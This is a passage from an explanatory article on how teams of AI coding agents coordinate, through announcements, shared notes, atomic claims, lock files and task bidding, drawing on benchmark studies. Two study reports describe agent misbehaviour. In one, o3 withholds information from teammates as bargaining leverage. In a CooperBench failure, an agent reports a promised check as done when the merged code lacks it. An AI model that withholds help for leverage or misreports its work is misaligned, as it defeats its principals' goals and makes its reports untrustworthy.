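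For coding agents, file lists are a better guide to which agents need an announcement. The program that runs the team can compare the lists and deliver A's announcement to every agent that has listed the configuration file, whether to read it or change it. This works only if the lists are complete, and B might not list the configuration file until it finds that the refund page needs a timeout.

Limiting how much agents can send also hurts their performance. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated road junction as a motivating example. Agents with unlimited messages almost always succeeded there, but a limit on the bits they could send per second cut their performance by about 10 to 30%. The paper's solution is to use messages only in training, so that each agent learns to estimate from its own observations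 what the messages would have contained. This requires the agents to train together.

### Where it stays

A direct message goes straight into the recipient's context, so the recipient is unlikely to miss it. But an agent that joins an hour later never receives it, and if the sender changes its plan, the old message stays in each recipient's context next to the new one.

In a shared notebook, A can correct its entry in place, and agents that join later can read it. A notebook also lets *n* agents write *n* entries instead of sending *n*(*n* − 1) messages. It reduces reading only if agents look up just the entries they need, such as those about a file they are about to edit.

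A shared task list puts A's announcement beside the bug it concerns, where B looks when choosing work. But to find out who is changing the configuration file, B would have to go through all ten bugs. The team can avoid this by filing each announcement under its task and under every file it names.

Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, tested the effect of giving agents a notebook when they planned trips of three to seven days within a budget and other constraints. Four specialist agents searched for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and other agents assembled the itinerary. The notebook recorded every search result for the assembling agents to consult. Without it, they had only the specialists' conversation to work from, and 17.5% of the plans contained at least one invented detail, such as a hotel that wasn't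 in the database.

With GPT-4o, the share of trips that met every constraint rose from 1.25% to 5%. The rates move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests about 80 trips and an increase from one successful trip to four. The share of individual user requirements that the plans met rose from 12.9% to 39.8%, which is firmer evidence.

Ou and colleagues then added an orchestrator, an agent that reads the conversation (but not the notebook) and decides which specialist goes next. It can return to an earlier decision. In their example, the only restaurant with vegetarian food pushes the trip over budget, so the team has to go back and find cheaper flights. With Claude Sonnet 4, the orchestrator raised the success rate to 25%, from 15% with a fixed order of specialists and 7.5% with a single agent. Failures on hotel constraints fell from 24.5% to 11%. But the team ran out of turns more often, and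 delivered a plan for 87.5% of the trips, compared with 96.25% under the fixed order.

The notebook in this study contained facts, and the specialists never read it, so the results don't show whether announcing intentions helps. They do support keeping exact names and numbers in a written record, which is a good reason to put interface decisions there. The specialists in the restaurant example shared one budget, and an early note of what each expected to spend might have made it unnecessary to revisit the flights, but Ou and colleagues didn't test that.

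### Exchanging plans before language models

The idea of coordinating through exchanged plans is almost forty years old. In 1987, Durfee and Lesser, in *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers*, described a method for networks of programs that work on parts of one problem. The standard example was a set of sensor stations tracking vehicles, each with data from its own area. *Partial global planning* works roughly as follows:

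1. Each station plans its own work.
2. It sends other stations a summary, with the main steps and their expected times, and leaves out details that it may still change.
3. A station that receives a summary checks whether the sender's goal and its own are parts of something larger, such as the path of a single vehicle that crosses both areas.
4. If they are, it merges the two plans into a partial global plan, which covers what each station will do, in what order, and where they will combine their results. The plan is "partial" because it need not include every station or the whole problem.
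5. The station reorders its own work to fit, for example by skipping an area that another station will cover or by first producing a result that the other needs.
6. When plans change, the stations send new summaries and repeat the merging.

Durfee and Lesser assumed that messages would be slow and bandwidth limited, so each station's information about the others would be incomplete, out of date and inconsistent. Stations agree on one plan where they can. Elsewhere, each acts on its own version as long as the cooperation is good enough. Durfee and Lesser's experiments illustrated several styles of cooperation among hand-written planners, so the results are only historical background for language models. But the summary in step 2 is close to the good announcement above, and coding agents with separate working copies also have incomplete and outdated information about each other.

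The stations' programmers decided what a summary contained. Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had small neural networks learn it. At every time step, each of their agents does the following:

1. It predicts the other agents' next actions from what it observes.
2. From those predictions and its own action, it predicts what it will observe next.
3. It asks its own policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) what it would do in that situation, given the messages it has received.
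4. It repeats this until it has an imagined trajectory of five steps, the first of which is the real present.
5. It compresses the trajectory into a message of three to five numbers and sends it to all the others, who can use it one step later.

The compression is a weighted sum. If $v_h$ is the encoded content of imagined step $h$, the message is

$$m=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_h v_h,\qquad \alpha_h=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_h/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

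Here $q$ encodes the messages the agent has just received, $k_h$ is a second encoding of step $h$, and both have length $d$. A step gets a large weight $\alpha_h$ if it matches those messages. Training adjusts the encodings according to how much the message improves the other agents' actions.

Kim and colleagues tested sharing imagined trajectories on three simulated tasks: predators catching prey, agents moving to assigned landmarks, and vehicles crossing a junction. In learning curves averaged over ten runs, it did better than no communication and four other message schemes. In the hardest predator task, where four agents had to split into pairs, it was the only scheme that improved on no communication.

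Two of the comparisons are relevant to what an announcement should contain. Agents that sent only their current observation and action did about as well as agents that sent nothing. Agents that computed the forecast but kept it to themselves did worse than agents that shared it, so the benefit came from sharing the forecast and not just from computing it.

The first comparison is weaker than it looks, because in these tasks every agent could already see where the others were. When Kim and colleagues limited the predators' view, the learned messages gave more weight to the next step (0.22 instead of 0.18) and less to the far end of the trajectory (0.14 instead of 0.20). The present had the largest weight with either view, about a third. Coding agents in separate working copies are closer to the predators with a limited view. A's discovery that the timeout causes the checkout bug is an observation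 worth sending along with the plan.

In one episode that Kim and colleagues describe, two predators both plan to go left. After the first exchange, one switches to the centre and the other keeps its plan, as a designer would want. But if both had switched, both announcements would have been wrong. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* calls this mismatch between announced intentions and final decisions "message deceiving", although no agent means to mislead. To prevent it, the paper proposes sending intentions only from leaders to followers.

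*Multi-Agent Coordination via Multi-Level Communication* (2022) deals with the same circularity by having each agent work out what it would do if it moved first and ignored everyone else. The agents share estimates of how valuable those futures are, and the one with the highest estimate moves first. The others choose after seeing its action. In the shop, A and B could both announce the login bug at the same moment, both withdraw, and then both take the checkout bug. If they post one at a time, and each reads the board before posting, the second avoids the clash.

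*IntNet* (2026) continues this line of work with simulated driving agents, which first exchange what they observe now and then what they expect to observe over the next few moments.

### Plans against one-bit signals

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compares designed plan messages with a signal whose meaning the agents had to invent. Two agents on a grid must end up on two different goals, and each sees only objects within two cells. In one version, an agent sends a single bit along with each action and learns through training what to use it for. In the other, the agent imagines its next three steps, much as in Kim and colleagues' method, and compresses them into eight symbols, each with eight possible values.

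| Grid | No messages | Learned one-bit signal | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The gap is very large, but it doesn't establish the claim in the title. No agents in the comparison sent their percepts (what they currently saw). The plan message also has 24 bits, while the learned signal has one. Enlarging the learned signal didn't help, since most versions with more values or symbols never got above a 1% success rate. So the structure of the message, or of the network that produced it, made training possible. It is less clear what the eight symbols conveyed. The agent builds its imagined steps from its current observation, so the message could also have carried the position of a goal that the other agent couldn't see.

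Someone who writes instructions for language models has less reason to worry about the failure of the learned signal, because the models already share a language. The writer's job is closer to Durfee and Lesser's, which was to decide what goes into the summary.

### Passing goals and subtasks between language models

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collaborative Intelligence*, built a system called REMALIS in which agents based on a language model send each other their intentions. It works in a loop:

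1. The agent works out its current intention from the situation and the feedback so far. The intention has four parts: a goal, a set of related subgoals, a probability for each possible next subgoal, and the teammate the agent would like to handle each one.
2. It sends the intention to teammates. On the receiving side, a small network turns the message into an estimate of what the sender intends.
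3. Each agent chooses its next subtasks and actions with those estimates in view.
4. The system summarises where the agents' subtasks failed to fit together and passes this back to the planning part, which can reorder the subtasks.

Compared with the shop announcement, this adds a request ("I'd like B to do this part") and an admission of uncertainty about what comes next. It has no separate place for files or interface decisions, which coding agents would need.

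Qiu and colleagues tested REMALIS on predicting traffic flow and on web tasks such as booking flights. One measure was the share of subtasks on which the agents were aligned:

| Intention sharing | Easy tasks | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 23% | 17% |
| Basic | 68% | 53% | 41% |
| Selective | 79% | 62% | 51% |
| Full | 91% | 71% | 62% |

The agents' coordination time on hard tasks also fell, from 1,198 milliseconds without communication to 521 with full sharing. Full sharing beat selective sharing at every level of difficulty. This is consistent with the arithmetic for small teams, since REMALIS has only seven acting agents.

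Better alignment didn't translate into an equally large gain in correct answers. On the traffic data, a single agent was right 42.5% of the time, the version with intention sharing 47.3%, and the complete system 58.7%. On the web tasks the figures were 38.9%, 42.7% and 55.4%. Less than a third of the improvement came with the intentions, and the rest came with the feedback loop and the part that reasons about other agents' strategies. (The paper's discussion credits some traffic scores to the web tasks, so its tables are the better guide.)

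The model behind REMALIS had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the accuracy figures are already out of date. A more lasting limit is that Qiu and colleagues trained the agents together, including the network that interprets incoming messages. Four off-the-shelf agents in the shop have not been trained together, so B will know that the timeout is now in milliseconds only if A has written it down.

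## What free messaging achieved in tests

Most builders use off-the-shelf models that have never trained together, give them a way to write to each other, and let them decide what to write. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested how well this works for pairs of coding agents. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust.

### Two agents with one feature each

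For each version of a library, experienced programmers wrote a pool of 2 to 12 new features, and every pair of features from a pool makes one task. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in 1.4 files. The programmers also wrote one solution per pool that contains all its features and passes all the tests, so the features are compatible. But they affect the same code, and in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict.

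Each agent sees only its own feature, works in its own copy of the code and can take up to 100 actions. It can message the other agent in plain English at any time, and the message appears in the recipient's next prompt. Both agents are told that their changes will be merged, asked to share their plans early with exact line ranges, and required to send a final status message. At the end, the evaluator merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

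Khatua and colleagues compared these pairs with pairs that had no message tool, and with a single agent that had to write both features:

| Model | One agent | Two agents, no messages | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 3% | 5% |

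The paper's summary gives a 25% success rate for pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, slightly lower than the rate implied by the counts in its appendix. By either figure, two agents succeeded a little more than half as often as one. The message tool made no significant difference for any model. The gap between one agent and two was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks, agents have effort left for coordination, and on the hardest ones a single agent usually fails too.

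On 46 tasks from three pools, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each additional agent adds a feature that has to work. If each feature in the two-agent teams succeeded independently, the chance per feature would be √0.686, or 83%, and teams of three and four would succeed 57% and 47% of the time. The actual rates are well below that, so the additional agents probably also interfered with each other's work.

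### Fewer conflicts and no more successes

The messages reduced merge conflicts, significantly for four of the five models. This didn't lead to more successes, partly because of how the evaluator merges code. It first tries an ordinary Git merge. If the result doesn't pass the tests, it tries a "union" merge, which keeps both agents' lines wherever they clash. If that also fails, a small language model cleans up trivial conflicts.

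With only the ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12.3% to 16.7%. With the union merge included, GPT-5 succeeded 26.7% of the time without messages and 26.6% with them, because the union merge let many pairs that had not exchanged messages succeed. So the messages mostly prevented conflicts that a mechanical merge could have repaired. Messages would help a team more than the benchmark suggests if its merges stop at the first textual conflict.

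Merge tools cannot repair semantic conflicts, and the agents' messages rarely addressed them. Khatua and colleagues distinguish agreeing on *where* to edit from agreeing on *what* the code should do. They trace one failure in Jinja2, a library for filling in text templates. Its `groupby` filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which should be off by default so that "CA" and "ca" go in the same group. The other had to add one called `reverse`. Both options belong in the same short list of the function's inputs, so separate edits would produce a textual conflict.

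The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about where to edit. The first agent reserved lines 1161 to 1230, the second waited, and the first then pointed out where `reverse` should go. To avoid a conflict, the second agent wrote both options into its own version. It reported in its status message that `case_sensitive` was on by default, but the first agent's code had it off. Neither agent noticed the difference, and the task failed.

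Khatua and colleagues think a single message with the exact default would have prevented this. That's plausible, since exact information was what worked in Muku's invoice test. But the first agent had already said that the default should match the library's `sort` filter, which ignores case, and the second agent wrote a different default. It would have been safer for the first agent to send a small test that fails if the default is wrong.

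### What the successful pairs wrote

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. Khatua and colleagues compared the conversations of pairs that avoided conflicts with those of pairs that didn't:

- **Early plans:** 29.4% of pairs had a merge conflict if a plan came in the first turn, and 51.5% if it didn't.
- **Plans and questions:** pairs without conflicts sent 2.04 plans for every question, and pairs with conflicts sent 1.31.
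- **Exact places:** successful pairs mentioned line numbers 32.6 times on average, compared with 22.5 for the others, and file paths 13.1 times, compared with 10.0.

These are correlations, because Khatua and colleagues didn't make some pairs plan early and prevent others from doing so. They told every agent to give an early plan with line ranges, so the comparison is between agents that followed the instructions and agents that didn't, and the first group may also merge more cleanly for other reasons. Easier tasks don't seem to explain the result, because early plans were associated with significantly fewer conflicts in seven of eight difficulty bands. The figures on questions are harder to interpret. An agent may ask more questions because it is already in trouble, so these figures don't justify telling agents to ask fewer.

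There is better evidence that the opening message matters. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a 6 × 6 maze. Each agent had a map with half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, in any format they liked. Nearly all of the 32 models did significantly worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps.

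Some pairs failed because they never agreed on how to name a square. In one exchange between two Grok 3 agents, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted the agents to the mistake.

Davidson and colleagues then varied which model wrote first. They scored each pair by the share of the distance to the goal it covered, so a score of 1 is roughly a solved maze. When the strong model o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. In another experiment, o3 wrote only the first message and a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini then replaced it, which still improved the result substantially. When it wrote that message, o3 had seen only half the maze, so it couldn't have supplied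 the route. It set out a coordinate system, listed its squares in that system and asked for the missing ones.

The reverse arrangement, in which two weak models began and o3 took over later, helped less the longer the weak models had talked. Agents tend to imitate the style of the messages they receive, and o3 did too. A builder with one strong model and several cheap ones should therefore let the strong one write first and have it state units, names and formats before anything else. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help.

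### Why pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed CooperBench runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner weren't doing the work | 42% | B said where it would insert a list of filters, and A went ahead as if that code would not exist |
| Commitment: an agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it |
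| Communication: the agents failed to exchange what they needed | 26% | "Which approach would you prefer?" got no answer |

With only 50 runs, each share could be off by about 13 percentage points, and some failures fit more than one row. In the Jinja2 case, the second agent ignored something its partner had mentioned, and the partner failed to check a status message. If the first two rows are roughly right, about three quarters of the failures happened even though an agent had announced the relevant plan. More messages would not have fixed those failures, because the agents needed to act on what they had read or do what they had said they would do.

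An unanswered question is harder to diagnose, because the agent may have overlooked it, been unable to help or decided not to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, built a game to tell these apart. Ten agents running the same model each hold some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can ask for pieces and send copies for free, and they keep their own copy of whatever they send. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Scripted players complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything they need, answering every request and submitting tasks immediately.

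Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, while o3-mini reached 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across the eight models, general ability had practically no relation to the result (a correlation of 0.16), although the paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less.

To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a script answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could play the game. It reached 15% when a script made every request and the agents only had to answer. In 39% of its private reasoning notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did this.

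o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17% of the maximum when the script made the requests, compared with 50% when it made its own. The script asks every holder for every missing piece, so some of what the study counts as unwillingness may be agents ignoring requests because there were so many.

Two simple changes helped some models complete many more tasks. Yadav and colleagues added three rules to the general goal: ask for everything you need, send what others ask for, and submit as soon as you can. With these rules, o3 completed about 63 tasks instead of 34, and GPT-5-mini's output doubled. With a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent, o3 completed about 100. The results of models that already cooperated barely changed. These are all 2025 models as well, but a rule such as "answer every question from a teammate before your next edit" is easy for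 a builder to include.

### Later models on the same tasks

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the CooperBench researcher Hao Zhu summarized the January result: "A single model is better than two agents sharing the work." The project has since tested GPT-5.5, a newer model, in several set-ups. The last column of the table below shows the set-up in which one agent leads and the other is a member. Each writes one feature, they share a task list and a scratchpad folder, and the lead combines the code. The last row counts only the tasks that remained after a later audit.

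| Model and tasks | One agent | Two peers, messages only | Two peers, shared Git | Lead and member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all tasks | 48% | 28% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, 50 tasks | 48% | 26% | 56% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 56% | – | 51% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, 469 audited tasks | 66% | – | 59% | 74% |

The 50-task figures come from CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*. GPT-5.5 pairs with messages alone still did about half as well as one agent, as GPT-5 pairs had. The sample is small, but a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap, with one agent solving 26 of 47 tasks and two peers solving 13.

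Access to the partner's code changed the result. With a shared Git server, each agent could fetch its partner's changes while it worked, and the peers came close to matching the single agent. On 50 tasks, the difference was too small to trust, with the peers ahead by 28 to 24 in one run and the single agent ahead by 27 to 25 in another. On the full set, the single agent led by 56% to 51%, as CooperBench (2026) reported in May. In about a third of the pairs with shared Git, both agents submitted identical code. The report attributes this to agents copying each other so readily that one feature replaced the other.

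The lead-and-member team is the only arrangement in the table that beat a single agent on the full set. In the project's ablations on 50 tasks, the complete set-up solved 31 and a single agent solved 24. The team did worse than the single agent when either of two parts was removed, solving 15 tasks without the scratchpad, which the agents used to share code, and 20 without the task list.

The team was more accurate than one agent but slower. Its median time was 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent, because the lead worked for about two more minutes after the member had finished. The peers with shared Git took 3 minutes 26 seconds. With a different agent program, the team's advantage over one agent shrank. On 50 tasks, the team scored 58%, one agent scored 56%, and the peers with shared Git scored 42%, according to CooperBench (2026). So the team's advantage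 depends on the software around the model as well as on how the agents are arranged.

Agents can also see each other's code by taking turns. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), the second agent began from the first agent's finished changes. On 28 closely linked tasks, working in parallel broke a feature that a single agent had got right in 7 tasks, while working in sequence never did. In a further test, the first agent also left a runnable check for its feature, which the second agent had to keep passing. The check raised success from 5 to 8 of 14 on the tasks where the researchers had found the problem, but lowered it slightly on two other sets. Over all three sets, the team succeeded on 20 of 38 tasks with the check and 19 without it. Such a check takes little effort, but it is useful mainly where later agents are known to break earlier work.

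The benchmark also has faults. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in 183 of the 652 tasks, the hidden tests require something that the descriptions leave open or contradict. One test requires the exact words "Editing failed", which no description mentions, and another uses the name `compression` for an input that the description calls `compress`. Agents can't solve this problem by coordinating, so the January scores understate what both single agents and pairs can do. The audit also matters for later work that uses the tasks, such as the 30-pair test planned in *Claim Plane*.

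Du and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because one of the systems, Relic, was their own. It was half a point behind the lead-and-member team before the exclusions and almost five points ahead after them, with 79% on the remaining tasks. But the other set-ups kept the same order after the audit, so it doesn't change the main finding that GPT-5.5 peers do worse than one agent, and a pair with a lead that integrates the code does better.

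### Messages that did raise scores

Messages helped much more in ALEM, a simulated survival world in which teams of three explore, gather materials, craft tools and fight. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models there in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. Some tasks need several agents to act on the same target in the same step. Others are handovers, in which one agent starts something and another must finish it within a short window. The benchmark scores these coordination tasks separately from ordinary progress, as a percentage of the maximum reward.

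All the models scored low, averaging about 6% overall. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on coordination with 17.5%, about the same as agents that had trained in the world for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 was close behind on ordinary tasks (11.8% to Gemini's 13.8%) but scored only 4.2% on coordination. Three of the researchers played one session and reached 18.9%, so the tasks are hard for people too.

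Tessera and colleagues then removed one part of the set-up at a time for two models. The table shows the effect on coordination scores at the hardest setting:

| Set-up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| No private scratchpad | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Little or no reasoning before acting | 9.7% | 5.5% |

Removing messages cut the coordination scores of both Gemini and Gemma by more than half and had little effect on ordinary tasks. Gemini's messages were more often about when to act (36%, compared with 22% for Gemma) and more often gave a teammate something to do (41%, compared with 31%).

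An agent's plan can help its teammates only if it appears outside the agent's private reasoning. Gemini's reasoning contained a plan of several steps 84% of the time, and Gemma's 66%. When it did, Gemini also wrote a plan in its scratchpad or a message 89% of the time, and Gemma 60%. Together, these rates mean that Gemini both reasoned through a plan and wrote one down about 74% of the time, and Gemma about 40%. These figures count both messages, which teammates read, and scratchpad entries, which they don't. Since 69% of Gemini's scratchpad entries contained an ordered plan, many of its plans may never have reached its teammates. Builders could measure how many do by logging agents' reasoning, scratchpad entries and messages separately.

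The results on ALEM and CooperBench probably differ because of what the agents have to agree on. In ALEM, a message like "mine the iron together at step 9" contains nearly everything a teammate needs, the agents share one world, and they find out within a few steps whether the plan worked. In CooperBench, the agents must also agree on how the code behaves, they can't see each other's edits, and their edits are merged when it's too late to fix anything.

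Tessera and colleagues tried six teams that mixed different models. All six had lower coordination scores than the average of the same models in single-model teams, by a mean of 3.3 points, although ordinary progress usually improved a little. In one mixed team, rotating the roles so that Gemini was the miner instead of the warrior raised the coordination score from 5.0% to 8.6%.

### Catching a bad plan before anyone acts

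Talking also takes time, which ALEM doesn't count against teams. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) gave teams limited real time in two simulated worlds, one about gathering resources and one about pushing heavy blocks. It compared agents that never communicate with teams in which a leader directs the others and teams that discuss their plans in a fixed order before anyone moves.

In the resource world, three GPT-5.4 agents scored an average of 809 without communication, 267 with a leader and 182 with ordered discussion. Results varied a lot across the five runs of each set-up, but the drop is large. It was partly due to lost time, as the silent agents completed about 100 steps and the discussing ones 54. The score per step also fell by more than half, so the agents that talked were choosing less valuable work. Later speakers tended to follow earlier ones instead of moving on to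 better resources.

Agents that could talk tried less often to collect something without the right tool or materials. The average shortfall fell from 0.24 without communication to 0.07 with discussion. As in CooperBench, the messages reduced one kind of mistake without improving the final result. A leader helped some weaker models in larger teams. Six GPT-5.4-mini agents scored 142 with a leader and 87 without, although that difference is within the spread of the runs.

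Yang and colleagues propose a way to make agents talk only when there is something to fix. It relies on four kinds of requirement that a joint task can have: the agents must be in the right places, act at the right time, be numerous and capable enough, and have completed whatever the task depends on. Their method, COOP²-Repair, works as follows:

1. Before anyone acts, each agent commits to a plan and names the task it is for.
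2. The program groups the plans by task and estimates, for each group, how likely it is to meet each requirement.
3. If an estimate falls below a threshold, the program opens a temporary channel for that group and names the requirement that is likely to fail.
4. The agents in the channel revise their plans. They can bring in others, whose work this interrupts.
5. The program then leaves that task alone for a while, so that the agents don't keep renegotiating it.

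Yang and colleagues report that repair improved task success and met more of the requirements, but agents sent more messages and spent more time deciding. In the run they trace, three GPT-5.4-mini agents had enough wood to make tools but kept planning to gather more. After the program opened a channel, the agents changed their plans to making tools and went on to collect stone and coal. The estimates come from simple hand-written rules, which are feasible in a game where the program knows exactly what each task requires.

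For coding agents, the program would have to take the requirements from the announcements. In the shop, it could detect that two agents both plan to change the configuration file, open a channel between them and identify the file. It could detect that one agent was using seconds and the other milliseconds only if both had written down their units.

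## Turning an announcement into a claim that others must respect

A program that compares announcements can warn two agents that they both plan to change the configuration file, but only after both have announced their plans. Until then, each can read the list of bugs, choose one and start work without knowing that the other has chosen the same bug.

### Two agents and one free bug

Suppose agents A and B look for work at about the same time, and each needs half a minute to choose:

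| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | reads the list | | bug 4 is free |
| 5 s | thinks | reads the list | bug 4 is free |
| 30 s | posts "I am fixing bug 4" | thinks | A has bug 4 |
| 35 s | starts work | posts "I am fixing bug 4" | A and B have bug 4 |

A faster channel wouldn't help, because a model can't take in new text halfway through a step. What B posts at 35 seconds depends on what it had read at 5 seconds. Programmers call this a *race condition* because the outcome depends on the timing of the agents' actions.

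Two agents are most likely to pick the same bug at the start, when all four read the same list at once. Later, they read it at different times. If a fix takes 20 minutes and the agents finish at random times, any one teammate has a 5% chance of reading the list within 30 seconds of A. The chance that at least one of three teammates does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and even then the two agents may pick different bugs.

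A and B will see each other's posts at their next step, but then both may withdraw or both may carry on. A rule that the earlier post wins prevents this only if both agents see the posts in the same order and the one that posted later obeys it.

An *atomic* operation prevents two agents from claiming the same bug because it checks that the bug is free and claims it in one uninterruptible step. The simplest version uses the file system command `mkdir`, which creates a folder and fails if one with that name already exists. If agents A and B both try to create `bug-4`, exactly one succeeds. Course slides from UT Austin teach this method for claiming tasks and note that any atomic claim would work. An ordinary file write is not atomic in this sense, because B's text would replace A's.

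Agents on different machines can claim a bug through a Git server, which by default rejects a push (an upload of changes) that doesn't build on the newest version. A adds a file named after the bug and pushes it. When B tries to push its own file for the same bug, the server rejects the push, and B has to download the newest version, where it finds A's file. Databases offer a third way, *compare-and-swap*, in which B asks the database to change the owner of bug 4 from nobody to B only if it is still nobody.

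With any of these, B's attempt to claim the bug at 35 seconds fails, and B picks another, having wasted half a minute of thinking instead of an hour of work. The failure message should name the current owner so that B knows whom to ask.

The claim works only if both agents use the same name for the same thing. If A creates `checkout-bug` and B creates `payment-timeout` for the same bug, both claims succeed. The bug's number on the shared list is a safer name than one the agents make up. The claim covers only the bug, so the configuration file needs its own claim.

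### Lock files in the compiler project

Lock files were the only coordination in a large experiment that Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described in February 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. There was no lead agent and no messaging. Each agent worked in a loop:

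1. It wrote a text file into a folder called `current_tasks`, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the later one to choose another.
2. It did the work, downloaded and merged the other agents' changes, uploaded its own, and removed the file.
3. The loop started a fresh session, which looked for the next task.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000. Merge conflicts were frequent, as one would expect when locks reserve tasks rather than files, but the agents could resolve them.

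The locks worked well while the tasks were separate. At first there were hundreds of failing tests, and each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which is a single enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Locks didn't help because a lock can only send an agent to a different task, and there was no other task. In terms of Amdahl's law, almost all of the work had become serial.

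Carlini solved this by dividing the work differently, without changing the locks. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler that could already compile the kernel, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it didn't, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down which ones caused the failure. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

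The same could happen unnoticed in the shop. If four of the ten bug reports are symptoms of one wrong timeout, four agents can hold four valid claims and write four fixes for the same fault.

### Giving a task to the best bidder

Lock files give each task to whichever agent asks first. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described an older method for networks of cooperating programs, in which the program with a task and the programs that could do it negotiate. Smith called this mutual selection in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980), because information goes both ways before either side chooses. A round works like this:

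1. A program with a task to give away, the manager for that task, announces it.
2. Programs that could do the task send bids, which describe how well placed they are to do it.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task.
4. The winner does the work and reports back. It may split the task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself.

One manager makes each award, so two agents can't both win the same task. In the shop, suppose agent A has just fixed the checkout bug and still has the payment code in its context. A might bid 60,000 tokens for "Customers sometimes pay twice", while agent C, which would have to read everything from scratch, might bid 200,000. If tasks went to whichever agent asked first, C might have got the bug by asking a second earlier.

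A round with an announcement, three bids and an award takes five messages. If each message has 100 tokens and goes to every agent, the round uses about 14,000 tokens under the earlier assumptions. That is a tenth of the 140,000 tokens that choosing A saves. If none of the agents has read anything yet, their bids will be similar and the round won't help choose between them. An agent that bids on two bugs before learning the result of either bid may win both, so it needs a way to decline or postpone one.

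A queue is simpler for agents without a manager. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lead agent with a shared queue from which agents claim tasks. This is meant to reduce the time agents spend waiting or redoing a teammate's work.

### Agents that stop while they hold a claim

Language models are poor at managing locks themselves. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file that they had to lock before changing. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents kept the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that more prompting didn't help and that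 the agents rarely used a tool for waiting on another agent's work.

Much of this came from letting a model hold a lock across several steps, each with its own thinking time. A builder can instead give agents a single tool, such as "claim bug 4". The program behind the tool locks the list, makes the change and unlocks it within milliseconds, so the model never handles the lock.

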